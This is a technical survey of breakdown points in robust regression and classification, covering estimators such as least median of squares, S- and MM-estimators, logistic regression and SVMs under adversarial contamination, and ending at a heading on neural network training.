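A leverage point is a point whose inputs lie far from those of the other points. Because of such points, every M-estimator with a nondecreasing ψ has a breakdown point of 1/N in regression with N observations, the same as least squares. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, trace this argument to work by Maronna, Bustos and Yohai in 1979. They add that the argument gave M-estimators a worse reputation than they deserve, because it assumes that the adversary can corrupt the inputs.

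In a planned experiment the inputs are known exactly and only the outputs can be wrong. If the adversary can change only the outputs of the ten clean observations above, it must change four to break the absolute loss, because the corrupted points must account for at least half the sum of the x-values. The most that any equivariant estimator can require is five. For a line with an intercept and evenly spaced inputs, the absolute loss has a breakdown point of about one quarter. The Cauchy loss attains the maximum breakdown point for an equivariant estimator, whatever the arrangement of fixed inputs, because it grows so slowly that a distant input adds almost nothing to a point's influence.

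When the inputs can be wrong too, generalised M-estimators can help by giving less weight to points with outlying inputs. Their breakdown point is higher than 1/N, but *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) gives an upper limit of 1/(p + 1) for the versions then in use, where p is the number of coefficients. This limit is one third for a straight line and 9% for ten coefficients. He, Simpson and Wang, in *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, later removed the dependence on p by combining such weights with redescending losses, and reached a breakdown point of 1/2 with the Cauchy loss.

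Andrew Siegel's repeated median, published in 1982, was the first regression method with a breakdown point of 50%. It computes each coefficient separately from medians over subsets of the data. Its weakness is that the estimate does not change correspondingly when the inputs are transformed linearly, for example by replacing two of them with their sum and difference.

### Least median and least trimmed squares

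Rousseeuw observed that statisticians trying to make least squares robust had always replaced the square and left the sum alone. He replaced the sum with a median:

minimise med rᵢ²

The least median of squares estimator goes back to a suggestion by Hampel in 1975. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, traces it further back to Tukey's "shorth", the mean of the shortest interval that contains half of the sample. For a straight line, the estimator finds the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half of the points, and returns the line through the middle of it.

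Leverage no longer helps a lone outlier, because the criterion ignores nearly half of the residuals altogether. To succeed, an adversary has to make a wrong plane fit about half of the data. The cheapest way is to choose a steep plane that passes through p − 1 clean points, which is always possible, and to put all the bad points on it. When the plane contains ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 points, the median squared residual is zero and no other plane can do better. The adversary needs ⌊n/2⌋ − p + 2 bad points for this, and Rousseeuw proved that fewer are not enough if the observations are in general position, meaning that any p of them determine a unique fit. The breakdown point is therefore

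(⌊n/2⌋ − p + 2)/n

The least median of squares estimator has a breakdown point of 6/20 for 20 observations and six coefficients. Minimising a squared residual ranked slightly above the median raises the breakdown point to 8/20, the maximum for any regression-equivariant estimator with the same numbers of observations and coefficients. Both breakdown points tend to one half as the number of observations grows.

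Rousseeuw tested several methods on 30 good points scattered around the line y = x + 2 and a cluster of 20 bad points centred on (7, 2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. A Huber M-estimator and two generalised M-estimators gave almost the same line, as expected, because 40% of the points were bad and the breakdown point of these estimators is at most one third. The repeated median gave a slope of 0.30, and least median of squares gave 0.97. The least median of squares line still followed the good points when there were 26 good points and 24 bad ones. The least squares residuals did not help to identify the outliers, since the largest ones belonged to good points.

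In a second test, Rousseeuw fitted a regression with six coefficients to 20 measurements of wood density, after replacing four of the measurements with outliers that were hard to see in the raw numbers. Only one least squares residual looked suspicious, and it belonged to a good observation. The least median of squares residuals showed all four outliers.

Regression estimators with a high breakdown point are less precise than least squares on clean data. Their efficiency is the variance of least squares divided by their own variance when the errors are normal. An estimator with an efficiency of 25% needs four times as much data as least squares for the same precision. The error of least median of squares shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/3) as the sample size n grows, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary estimators. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four,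 and the efficiency tends to zero. This did not trouble Rousseeuw much, because he regarded the method mainly as a tool for exploring data.

His second proposal, least trimmed squares, keeps the sum but applies it only to the h smallest squared residuals, with h slightly above n/2:

minimise r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎

Least trimmed squares has the same breakdown point as least median of squares, and its error shrinks at the ordinary rate. Its efficiency is still very low. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* (Salibian-Barrera and Yohai, 2006) gives it as 7.13%, so with normal errors the estimator needs about fourteen times as much data as ordinary least squares to reach the same precision.

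### S-estimators

Least squares, least median of squares and least trimmed squares all look for the coefficients that make the residuals least spread out. They differ only in how they measure spread. Rousseeuw and Yohai turned this into a general method in 1984. Take a bounded loss ρ with maximum ρ_max and a constant b. For each candidate β, compute the residuals and find the scale s that solves

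(1/n) Σ ρ(rᵢ/s) = b

The S-estimate is the β with the smallest s. If ρ(u) = u², which is unbounded, and b = 1, then s is the root mean square of the residuals and the S-estimate is the least squares estimate.

The breakdown point follows from comparing the true plane with a steep plane on which an adversary has placed a share ε of the data, all of it far out. At the true plane, the clean residuals are moderate and the bad ones are very large, but the bad points can add at most ε·ρ_max to the average. If this is less than b, a moderate s solves the equation. If it is more than b, s must grow with the bad residuals, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily large by moving the bad points further out.

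The steep plane has zero residuals at the bad points and large residuals at the clean ones, which can contribute at most (1 − ε)·ρ_max. If this bound exceeds b, s must grow as the plane gets steeper. If it is less than b, no positive s solves the equation, and s is set by convention to zero, its smallest possible value.

The true plane is therefore safe from an arbitrarily steep rival only if ε·ρ_max < b and (1 − ε)·ρ_max > b. Once either condition fails, the adversary wins. In large samples, and as long as the clean inputs do not pile up in a subspace, this gives

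ε\* = min( b/ρ_max, 1 − b/ρ_max )

*On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression* (2007) states the same result for a loss with a maximum of 1, where the breakdown point is min{b, 1 − b}. Setting b to half of the loss's maximum, ρ_max, gives a breakdown point of one half.

The choice of b also determines whether s matches the true standard deviation on clean normal data. For the two to match, b must equal the average of ρ(Z), where Z is a standard normal variable. With the biweight, the constant c then determines b, the breakdown point and the efficiency. A breakdown point of one half requires c = 1.547. The 12% of clean points that lie more than 1.547 standard deviations from the plane then have no pull on the fit, and a point's pull begins to weaken beyond 0.69 standard deviations, where about half of the clean data lies.

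In large samples, an S-estimator is as precise as an M-estimator with the same ψ. Their efficiency under normal errors is [E ψ′(Z)]² / E[ψ(Z)²]. For the biweight, this efficiency is as follows.

| Breakdown point | c | Efficiency | Data needed, relative to least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.547 | 28.7% | 3.5 times |
| 40% | 1.988 | 46% | 2.2 times |
| 30% | 2.560 | 66% | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 3.420 | 85% | 1.2 times |
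| 10% | 5.182 | 97% | 1.04 times |

Salibian-Barrera and Yohai report the same 28.7% efficiency at a breakdown point of one half. *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* (2015) cites a 1992 result by Ola Hössjer that no S-estimator, whatever its ρ, can combine a high breakdown point with high efficiency under normal errors.

Efficiency and breakdown also leave out the damage done by moderate contamination. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai compare the maximum bias of three estimators that all have a breakdown point of 50%, using normal inputs and errors:

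| Corrupted share | Least median of squares | S-estimator (biweight) | Least trimmed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| 20% | 1.52 | 1.65 | 2.02 |

Least median of squares is the least precise of the three estimators on clean data but has the smallest worst-case error on contaminated data. At 10% contamination, the worst-case errors of all three are at least about six times the median's 0.14 in the location problem, although all three have the same breakdown point as the median.

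### MM-estimators

An S-estimator uses a single constant for two purposes. Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, separated them with a procedure in three stages:

1. Compute an initial estimate β₀ with a high breakdown point, usually an S-estimate. It does not have to be efficient.
2. Compute a robust scale s from the residuals of β₀, and keep it fixed from then on.
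3. Starting from β₀, minimise Σ ρ₁(rᵢ/s) over β, where ρ₁ is a bounded loss with a larger constant c₁.

The third stage does not lower the breakdown point. When both losses are scaled to a maximum of 1, ρ₁ never exceeds the first loss, because c₁ is larger than the first constant. The average of ρ₁(rᵢ/s) at β₀ is therefore at most b, and the minimisation can only reduce it. At an arbitrarily steep plane, nearly every clean point would have a loss of 1, and the average would be at least 1 − ε. As long as 1 − ε is greater than b and s has remained finite, the final estimate cannot be such a plane.

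The constant c₁ can therefore be chosen for efficiency. With the biweight, c₁ = 4.685 gives 95% efficiency, compared with 28.7% for the first-stage S-estimate. *The shooting S-estimator for robust regression* (2015) describes a breakdown point of 50% and an efficiency of 95% as the standard settings. MM-estimators have become one of the most widely used robust regression methods, according to the review *Robust Linear Regression* (2014).

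A larger c₁ raises efficiency but lets moderately distant outliers back into the fit, which can increase the maximum bias. Neither of the two numbers measures this effect. The review therefore recommends an efficiency of 85% (c₁ = 3.44). *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* explains this choice by noting that, with normal inputs and errors, an MM-estimator tuned to 85% has the same maximum bias as the S-estimator it started from.

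High-breakdown estimators can also perform poorly under very small amounts of contamination. *A local breakdown property of robust tests in linear regression* (1991) proved that every estimator based on residuals alone, which includes all of those above from least median of squares onwards, has poor local robustness by one measure, even if its breakdown point is one half. Generalised M-estimators have low breakdown points but can do better under very small contamination because they also use the inputs.

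Klooster and Nielsen object to judging estimators by efficiency under normal errors and breakdown point together, because these measures describe only data with no contamination and data with a great deal of it. An estimator can do well on both and still behave in unknown ways at contamination levels in between. In their model, the proper benchmark is the average of the good observations, which an analyst could compute only by knowing which ones they are. They regard least trimmed squares as efficient by that benchmark, despite its 7% efficiency on clean normal data. An analyst who expects real contamination therefore has less reason to prefer a method just because it has 95% efficiency on clean normal data.

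### Searching for the minimum

These guarantees apply to the exact minimiser. A formula gives the single minimum of the squared loss, but the criteria of high-breakdown estimators usually have many local minima. In Salibian-Barrera and Yohai's simulated data, these minima were typically of two kinds, some near the true coefficients and others near the plane through the outliers. Finding the exact least trimmed squares fit means choosing which half of the observations to keep, and checking every half is feasible only for small datasets.

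The usual approximation draws p observations at random, fits a plane exactly through them, and computes the criterion for that plane on the whole dataset. After many draws it keeps the best plane. A plane through even one bad point is likely to be useless, so at least one subset should be clean. If a share ε of the data is bad, a subset is clean with probability of about (1 − ε)^p. To get at least one clean subset with probability 1 − α, the number of draws must satisfy

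N ≥ log α / log(1 − (1 − ε)^p)

For a 99% chance, this gives:

| Coefficients (p) | 20% corrupted | 50% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | about 145 |
| 20 | 398 | 4.8 million |
| 50 | 322,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 22 billion | 6 × 10³⁰ |

More observations do not change these numbers, but every additional coefficient at 50% corruption doubles them.

A clean subset may still give a poor plane, because a plane fitted exactly through p points also fits their noise. *Inconsistency of Resampling Algorithms for High Breakdown Regression Estimators* (Hawkins and Olive, 2002) derives the distribution of the error in the coefficients for standard normal inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 1. By its formula, the coefficient vector of a plane through 20 clean points is typically at a distance of about 6.5 from the true one. Only a tiny fraction of the clean subsets give a plane accurate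 enough to separate good points from bad.

Modern algorithms therefore improve each candidate before evaluating it. For least trimmed squares, they fit a plane, keep the h observations with the smallest residuals, refit to those by least squares, and repeat. For S-estimators, Salibian-Barrera and Yohai use a weighted least squares fit in which each point's weight falls as its residual grows, and they prove that this step never increases s. Their "fast-S" algorithm applies a few such steps to every candidate, then refines only the best ones until they converge.

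They tested the algorithm on samples of 400 observations with 36 coefficients, in which 10% of the data were leverage points on a plane with the wrong slope. When the outliers had a slope of 1.2 and the true slope was 0, the search ended at the wrong minimum in 84% of samples without improvement steps and in 7% with them. The search with improvement steps did better even though it drew fewer than a quarter as many subsets. The established algorithm for least trimmed squares failed in 86% of samples. All of these estimators have a nominal breakdown point of 50%, so at 10% contamination the outcome depended mostly on the criterion and the search.

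The remaining guarantee depends on what the adversary knows. If the bad data are in place before the computer draws its random subsets, the formula for N still guarantees, with probability 1 − α, that the whole procedure has a breakdown point of at least ε. Hawkins and Olive apply a similar calculation to massive outliers. With 500 subsets and an 80% chance of success, the procedure should tolerate up to 24% outliers when there are 20 coefficients and 11% when there are 50. Even this assumes that each clean subset at least partly separates good data from bad.

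An adversary who knows the subsets in advance can spoil every starting point by corrupting one observation in each of the K subsets, so the breakdown point is at most K/n. For 500 subsets and 50,000 observations, it is at most 1%. The exact estimator tolerates corruption in a fixed fraction of the data, but the computed version with a fixed K tolerates fewer than K corrupted observations, however much clean data is added. Rousseeuw (1993) noted earlier that the search can break down. Ruling this out requires on the order of n^p random subsets, or on the order of n with a designed scheme that he proposed.

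Hawkins and Olive prove that using a fixed number K of random subsets makes the estimate inconsistent even on clean data, meaning that it does not approach the truth as the sample grows. The best of K random planes stays some distance from the true one, and refitting it to the nearest points does not remove the error. Simulations had suggested otherwise because they used small datasets. With 100 observations and three coefficients there are only 161,700 possible subsets, and a random draw of 3,000 will probably include one of the best forty.

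Hawkins and Olive's example with real data suggests that a more thorough search does not always help to expose errors. In a table of body measurements of 87 men, a clerical error put the heights of five men in the column for head length. According to the table, these men were about 0.75 inches tall and had heads more than five feet long. Hawkins and Olive predicted height from the other measurements with six standard fits, four of which were versions of least median or least trimmed squares. Five of the six fits accommodated the errors. The sixth exposed them, but it had a worse value of its own criterion than another run of the same method, so a more thorough search would have rejected it. Fewer than 6% of the records were wrong, and the coefficients stayed finite, which is all that a breakdown point of one half guarantees at that level.

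### How high a breakdown point is worth having

Critics pointed out early that a high breakdown point alone is weak evidence that an estimator is good. *A Note on High Breakdown Regression Estimators* (Oldford, 1983) constructs an estimator that discards observations whose output y lies very far from the median output, then applies least squares to the rest. Its breakdown point tends to 1/2 because the remaining outputs are bounded, which keeps the slope finite. But the rule ignores the inputs, so one observation with an ordinary y and an enormous x can flatten the fitted line almost completely. Rousseeuw agreed with the criticism and called a good breakdown point more of a necessary condition than a sufficient one, since an analyst who uses a vulnerable method cannot rule out the kind of contamination that damages it.

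Huber, who had helped to define the finite-sample breakdown point in 1983, later thought that regression specialists had overemphasized it. In his 2002 retrospective on Tukey, he blamed this partly on Tukey's emphasis on extreme distributions and partly on his own paper with Donoho. He wrote that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point close to 50% is "just as foolish" as uncritically using a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%, and he was sure that Tukey would have agreed.

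People who routinely apply these methods tend to take a different view. Riani, Atkinson and Perrotta prefer methods that resist 50% of outliers in large samples. One argument for this is that the extra protection seems to have no downside. *The shooting S-estimator for robust regression* keeps its MM-estimator at 50% on the grounds that lowering the breakdown point would not increase efficiency. Rousseeuw argues that the alternatives fail too early, because with several inputs a limit of 1/(p + 1) is within the range of very common contamination levels. He also mentions ancient astronomical records and careless medical data as cases of heavy contamination. He advises running least squares and a robust method side by side and investigating if they disagree. By Huber's account, Tukey gave much the same advice.

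The argument from efficiency is sound for exact MM-estimators, but a breakdown point of 50% requires a much longer search. With 20 coefficients, the search needs 398 random subsets to handle 20% corruption and 4.8 million to handle 50%. Software that draws a few hundred subsets therefore protects against little more than 20% corruption in such a problem, even if the estimator it approximates has a breakdown point of 50%.

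## Classifiers: what breakdown means when outputs are bounded

A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%, however corrupted its training data, so the standard definition of breakdown, an error that grows without limit, cannot apply to it. The definition can still apply to an unbounded quantity, such as the fitted coefficients. The alternative is to specify in advance which classifiers count as useless and define breakdown as producing one of them.

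*Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point* (Zhao, Yu and Liu, 2018) gives a small example that helps compare the options. Two classes of 100 points each lie in a plane. The positive points are normally distributed around (1, 0) and the negative points around (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear classifier computes the score b + β′x for a point x and predicts the class from the sign of the score, so its boundary is the line where the score is zero. The best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, which misclassifies about 16% of new points. Multiplying b and β by the same positive number changes the scores but none of the predictions.

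### Slopes that shrink to zero

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β′x)))

The usual fit minimises the sum of negative log-probabilities of the observed labels. In the example, the true slopes are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

These slopes can become infinite even on clean data. If a line separates the two classes perfectly, making the vector β longer keeps lowering the loss, so no finite minimum exists. An adversary can therefore make the estimate infinite by replacing the points where the classes overlap. Andreas Christmann showed in 1994 that the number of replacements required equals the number of overlapping observations for every sensible estimator. A breakdown point defined this way therefore describes the dataset and can't be used to distinguish a robust method from a fragile one.

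Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, therefore let the adversary add points but not remove any. They proved that the estimate then stays finite. With all coefficients at zero, every point has a loss of log 2 wherever it lies, so the best fit to n clean points and m outliers has a total loss of at most (n + m) log 2. Since the clean classes overlap, every boundary leaves some clean point on the wrong side. For coefficient vectors (b, β) of length 1, the score of the worst-placed clean point is wrong by at least some amount δ. A vector of length L multiplies this by L and gives that point a loss of more than Lδ. Hence

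L ≤ (n + m) log 2 / δ

This limit depends on how many outliers there are but not on where they lie. In linear regression, by contrast, a single added outlier can make the slope as large as the adversary likes.

Croux and colleagues proved that an adversary can still bring all the slopes as close to zero as it wants with two outliers per input variable. In the example this takes four outliers, or about 2% of the enlarged dataset of 204 points. The adversary puts one positive and one negative point at (A, 0), does the same at (0, A), and makes A very large. Suppose A is 100,000 and the fitted slope for x₁ is only 0.01. With a moderate intercept, the score at (A, 0) is then about 1,000, and so is the loss of the negative point there. Setting all coefficients to zero would give a total loss of only 204 × log 2, or about 141. An intercept of −1,000 could cancel the score at (A, 0), but every clean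 positive point would then have a loss of about 1,000. The total loss can therefore stay low only if the slopes shrink. With d inputs, the breakdown point is at most 2d/(n + 2d), which tends to zero as the sample grows.

A slope of zero means that the inputs have no influence on the predicted probability. Croux and colleagues add that this failure is harder to notice than an infinite estimate, because standard errors grow with an exploding estimate but don't reveal that slopes have vanished.

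One outlier can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Croux and colleagues tested this on a classic dataset of 39 observations of whether the blood vessels in the fingers constrict after a breath, with the volume and rate of the breath as inputs. Without an outlier, the fitted slopes were 5.2 and 4.6. Adding a distant point with the correct label left them almost unchanged. Adding a point equally far away, but on the wrong side for its label, moved both slopes towards zero and reduced accuracy to nearly 50%. The estimates from a weighted version of the method, which gives no weight to points with outlying inputs, changed little in either case.

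But slopes can shrink toward zero without making predictions much worse. In a simulation with 100 clean points and 11 mislabelled leverage points, the two slopes shrank by more than 80% on average, but the share of clean points classified correctly fell only from 63.8% to 59.4%. Shrinking both slopes by the same factor changes the predicted probabilities much more than it moves the decision boundary.

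### A breakdown point of 99%

Davies and Gather give a version of logistic regression with a far higher breakdown point. With labels y of 0 or 1 and predicted probabilities p, it minimises the average over all points of

(y − p)² + λ(b + β′x)²

where λ is a small positive constant. The second term penalises large scores and keeps the coefficients finite even if a line separates the classes. Davies and Gather let the adversary replace points, and define breakdown as an infinite estimate. For k inputs and clean points in general position, the breakdown point is 1 − k/n. In the running example this is 99%, since the adversary must replace 198 of the 200 points.

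The proof starts with all coefficients at zero, where every p is one half and the average is exactly 1/4. The minimum can't be higher than that, so no point in the dataset can have a score larger than ½√(n/λ). If k + 1 clean points remain, the bounds on their scores also bound all the coefficients.

The same inequality shows that the figure means little. Suppose the adversary replaces a single point with one at (A, 0), with either label. Its score, b + Aβ₁, must stay below the same limit, and b is bounded too, so β₁ must shrink towards zero as A grows. One replacement for each of the k inputs is therefore enough to drive all the slopes towards zero. The breakdown point, as Croux and colleagues define it, is at most k/n, which is 1% in the example.

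A rule that always sets every coefficient to zero would have a breakdown point of 1 by this definition, but 0 by Tyler's. The rule is even equivariant under the natural symmetry here, swapping the two labels, which only reverses the sign of the coefficients and cannot send them to infinity. Davies and Gather do not present their figure as an achievement, and remark that values near 1 have been easy to reach wherever equivariance does not rule them out.

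### The direction of the boundary

Since the length of β does not affect the predictions, Zhao and colleagues look at its direction. If β₀ is the best coefficient vector for clean data and β̂ the one fitted after m of n points have been replaced, their angular breakdown point is

min { m/n : β̂′β₀ ≤ 0 for some choice of the m replacements }

The classifier breaks down when the angle between the two vectors reaches 90 degrees. In the running example, a boundary through the midpoint between the classes has an error of 16% at 0 degrees, 24% at 45, 31% at 60, 43% at 80 and 50% at 90. Beyond 90 degrees the error exceeds 50%, so reversing the classifier's predictions would improve it.

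A single outlier can break any linear classifier of this kind whose loss grows without limit for badly misclassified points. This includes logistic regression, the standard support vector machine and AdaBoost, which uses an exponential loss. The adversary places a positive point very far away in the direction −β₀. Any β with a component along β₀ would give that point an enormous loss, so the fitted β must lie in the other half of the possible directions. The clean data still determine the choice within that half, so the outlier does not cause breakdown in Genton and Lucas's sense, even though the boundary may be useless.

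Zhao and colleagues replaced one of the 200 points in the example with a positive outlier near (−240, 0). The boundaries of all three methods became almost perpendicular to the best boundary, and the errors rose to about 45%, but the coefficients stayed finite. A penalty on large coefficients does not help, since it limits the length of the coefficient vector but not its direction.

With a bounded loss, the adversary has to corrupt a share of the data, not just one point, to cause breakdown. Let C be the largest possible loss. Let Δ be the difference, on the clean data, between the lowest average loss of any classifier and the lowest of any classifier at 90 degrees or more from the clean fit. Zhao and colleagues prove that breakdown requires at least nΔ/(4C) replacements. For the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᵘ) with u the score times the label (+1 or −1), C is 1. In the running example, with a large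 sample and hardly any penalty, the two lowest averages are about 0.16 and 0.50, so Δ is about 0.34 and breakdown takes at least 8.5% of the data. A direct count doubles this bound. Each replacement can add at most 1 to the total loss of the good fit and take at most 1 from that of a rival, so closing the gap takes at least 17% of the data.

As in robust regression, the guarantee concerns the exact minimum, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens at other local minima.

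Limiting the inputs works as well as limiting the loss. Kernel methods fit a linear classifier to transformed inputs, so the boundary can be curved in the original space. A polynomial kernel maps distant inputs to distant points, so an adversary can cause breakdown with at most as many outliers as the transformed space has dimensions. For quadratic boundaries in two inputs, that limit is six, however large the dataset. A Gaussian kernel maps every input to a vector of length 1, so there are no leverage points, and the number of outliers needed for breakdown grows with the sample size even if the loss is unbounded.

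The angle is an imperfect measure of failure. It ignores the intercept, so a boundary that points in the right direction but lies far to one side of all the data does not count as broken down, even though it puts every case in the same class. The angle also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the best vector is (1, 1) and the fitted one is (1, −0.5), so the angle between them is 72 degrees. Measuring the second input in units twice as large doubles its coefficient in both vectors, and the angle becomes 108 degrees. The predictions are the same, but only the second version has broken down under the definition.

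According to *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021), Qian and colleagues extended the angular version to more than two classes in 2019. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) also rejects the size of the estimate as a measure of breakdown, and proposes comparing breakdown with a loss gradient that keeps changing direction.

### Support vector machines that discard points

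A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, made it robust in much the same way as least trimmed squares. Their method discards the share μ of points that fit worst and fits the boundary to the rest. A second setting, ν, controls the number of points that determine the boundary. That number is at least (ν − μ)n.

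They define the breakdown point as the largest share of replaced points at which the fitted function stays finite. Let r be the smaller class's share of the clean data. With a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian, the breakdown point is exactly μ if

μ < r/2 and ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ)

If the second inequality fails, the breakdown point is lower than μ, even though the method still discards that share of the data.

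The inequalities come from counting the points left in the smaller class. To fit a boundary, the method needs at least (ν − μ)n/2 points from each class. An adversary can replace μn points in the smaller class, and the trimming step may discard another μn good ones. The remaining (r − 2μ)n points must still meet that minimum. In a dataset of 200 with equal classes and μ = 10%, the adversary replaces 20 of the 100 positive points and trimming may remove 20 more, which leaves 60. The fit therefore works only if ν is at most 0.7.

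Even with classes of equal size, μ has to stay below one quarter. If only 1% of a bank's transactions are fraudulent, μ has to stay below 0.5%, because the adversary can concentrate on the rare class. A breakdown point given as a share of the whole dataset can therefore look small or large depending on how the classes are balanced.

Kanamori and colleagues tested the inequality on 200 points in two spirals. With a Gaussian kernel, the coefficients became large where the settings violated the inequality, and the worst test errors approached 50%. With a linear kernel, the error was about 50% even on clean data, because no straight line separates two spirals, so a classifier can have finite coefficients and still not work.

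### The error rate under malicious noise

The most direct approach is to ask what error rate a learning method can still guarantee. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied this question using a model Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each training example is clean with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the true rule and everything the learner has done so far chooses both the input and the label. The learner must do well for any true rule and any distribution of clean inputs, and its error is measured only on clean inputs.

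Kearns and Li proved that no method can guarantee an error below e once the corrupted share reaches

ε = e/(1 + e)

Solving for e gives ε/(1 − ε), the smallest error that a method can guarantee when a share ε of the data is corrupted. The result holds even with unlimited data and computing time, and for nearly every class of rules of interest.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same data. In a simplified version, one input u makes up a share e of the clean data, and the two worlds differ only in its correct label. Take e = 10% and 1,100 training examples, of which 1,000 are clean and 100 corrupted. In the first world, the clean data contain u 100 times with its correct label, positive, and the adversary adds 100 negative copies. In the second, the correct label is negative and the adversary adds 100 positive copies. The training set is the same in both worlds, so whichever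 label the learner gives u, it is wrong in one of them, with an error of 10%. The corrupted share of the training set is 100/1,100, or e/(1 + e).

If u makes up half of the clean data, the same attack requires a corrupted share of one third and leaves an error of 50%, so no learner can guarantee a lower error than random guessing.

As in the shift argument for the median, the adversary copies some of the clean data, and no rule can distinguish the copy from the original. Exactly half of the examples at u are corrupted, which is the same as the median's limit. Across the whole dataset, the limit is one third because the adversary needs to copy only the half of the clean data that lies at u.

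The arguments differ in how many corrupted points a larger error requires. In the median argument, the adversary can move the copy from a distance of 1,000 to a distance of 1,000,000 without adding points, so the possible error jumps from finite to unlimited once the adversary has enough points. In classification, the adversary can cause an error on 10% of inputs only by matching the clean data on those 10%, and an error on 20% takes about twice as many corrupted points, so the damage grows steadily with the corrupted share.

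The unavoidable error depends heavily on the model of corruption. If labels are flipped at random, each with the same probability, many efficient methods can be adapted to reach any accuracy as long as that probability is below one half, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes. With 30% of the data corrupted, the unavoidable error may therefore be close to zero or as high as 43%.

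The limit of one third also assumes that the classifier gives each input a fixed label. A classifier that tosses a coin at u is wrong half the time in both worlds, which halves the error. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that learners can reach this halved error with a reasonable amount of data, settling a question from 1999. He also worked out the best possible errors for an adversary who sees the clean sample and replaces points of their choice:

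| Adversary and classifier | Lowest error a learner can guarantee | At 10% corrupted | Reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, fixed labels | ε/(1 − ε) | 11.1% | 1/3 |
| Malicious, randomised labels | ε/(2(1 − ε)) | 5.6% | 1/2 |
| Replacement, fixed labels | 2ε | 20% | 1/4 |
| Replacement, randomised labels | 3ε/2 | 15% | 1/3 |
| Replacement, randomised labels, known input distribution | ε | 10% | 1/2 |

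The advantage of randomised labels depends on inputs that occur many times, such as u. If u stands for a region with many different points, a classifier can give half of them a fixed positive label and half a fixed negative one, and do about as well as by tossing coins. Blanc shows that without such repeated inputs, fixed labels can achieve nearly the same error as randomised ones. One third is therefore too pessimistic as a limit for malicious noise on data like the running example, where no point occurs twice.

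### Thresholds and curves

Definitions based on the coefficients give a threshold, because an estimate either stays within bounds or does not. But this threshold is a poor guide to predictions, and it can be 99% or 1% for the same method, depending on whether infinite or vanishing slopes count as failure. The angular definition also gives a threshold, at 90 degrees, which has a clear meaning when the classes are balanced and evenly scattered, although the error rate does not jump there.

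Zhao and colleagues illustrated this on real data by training classifiers on 100 breast tumours, half of them malignant, after flipping between 0 and 50 of the labels at random. The average test errors of logistic regression, AdaBoost and the support vector machine rose with the number of flipped labels, reaching 44% to 47% at 50 flips. At that level, angular breakdown occurred in 48% to 61% of their runs, compared with 8% for the sigmoid loss. The 8% is less impressive than it looks, because the sigmoid method must have learned which class was malignant from the 100 correctly labelled tumours used to tune each method. With half the labels flipped at random, the training data no longer contain that information.

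A limit on the error rate gives a curve, and turning it into a threshold requires choosing the error rate at which a classifier counts as useless. He's criterion of random guessing suggests 50% for two equally common classes. But if a disease affects 1% of patients, declaring everybody healthy gives an error rate of only 1%, so a classifier with a 5% error rate may be worse than no test.

The curve is more useful than any single point on it because a user can start from the error they can accept and find the corresponding limit on corruption. Under malicious noise with fixed labels, guaranteeing at most 5% error requires a corrupted share below 4.8%, and guaranteeing at most 1% requires a share just below 1%. Corruption well below one third can therefore rule out the accuracy that most applications need. These limits apply to the average error over all inputs, and an adversary targeting a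 single prediction may need far fewer corrupted examples.

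## Breakdown points defined for neural networks

A network that predicts a quantity, such as a price or a sound level, can make errors of any size. Breakdown can therefore mean an unbounded error, as it does for a fitted line, but the definition must specify what becomes unbounded. Linear regression can use the coefficients, because huge coefficients produce huge predictions, but a network's weights have no such simple relation to its predictions.

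### Weights and predictions

Consider a network with one hidden neuron:

f(x) = v · max(0, wx + b)

Repeatedly doubling w and b and halving v sends w to infinity without changing any prediction. Another common type of neuron computes 1/(1 + exp(−w(x − t))), which always lies between 0 and 1. As w grows, the curve approaches a step at t, but the predictions remain finite. A breakdown point defined on the weights would count both cases as failures.

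The weights can also stay finite while the network is useless. Suppose that training minimises

(1/n) Σ ρ(rᵢ) + λ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, λ is a positive constant and the loss ρ never exceeds 1. A network with all weights at zero has a total of at most 1, so the best network must satisfy ‖θ‖² ≤ 1/λ. This holds even if an adversary replaces every data point. Davies and Gather's version of logistic regression owed its breakdown point of 99% to the same kind of argument.

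A 2013 result gives linear regression a high breakdown point if it combines a trimmed loss with a penalty on the coefficients. The result extends easily to neural networks, but in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, Okuno and Yagishita (2023) found that networks fitted with a trimmed loss still bent towards the outliers. They trace the remedy to Stromberg and Ruppert, who proposed in 1992 to define breakdown for nonlinear models on the model's outputs instead of its parameters. This functional breakdown point depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function cannot affect it.

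Sakata and White objected in 1995 that outputs are not the right criterion for every family of models, and argued that the definition should suit the family. For example, the decay curve e^(−θx), with θ and x positive, only takes values between 0 and 1, so its outputs cannot become infinite even if the estimate of θ is wrong by a factor of a million.

### Weights during training

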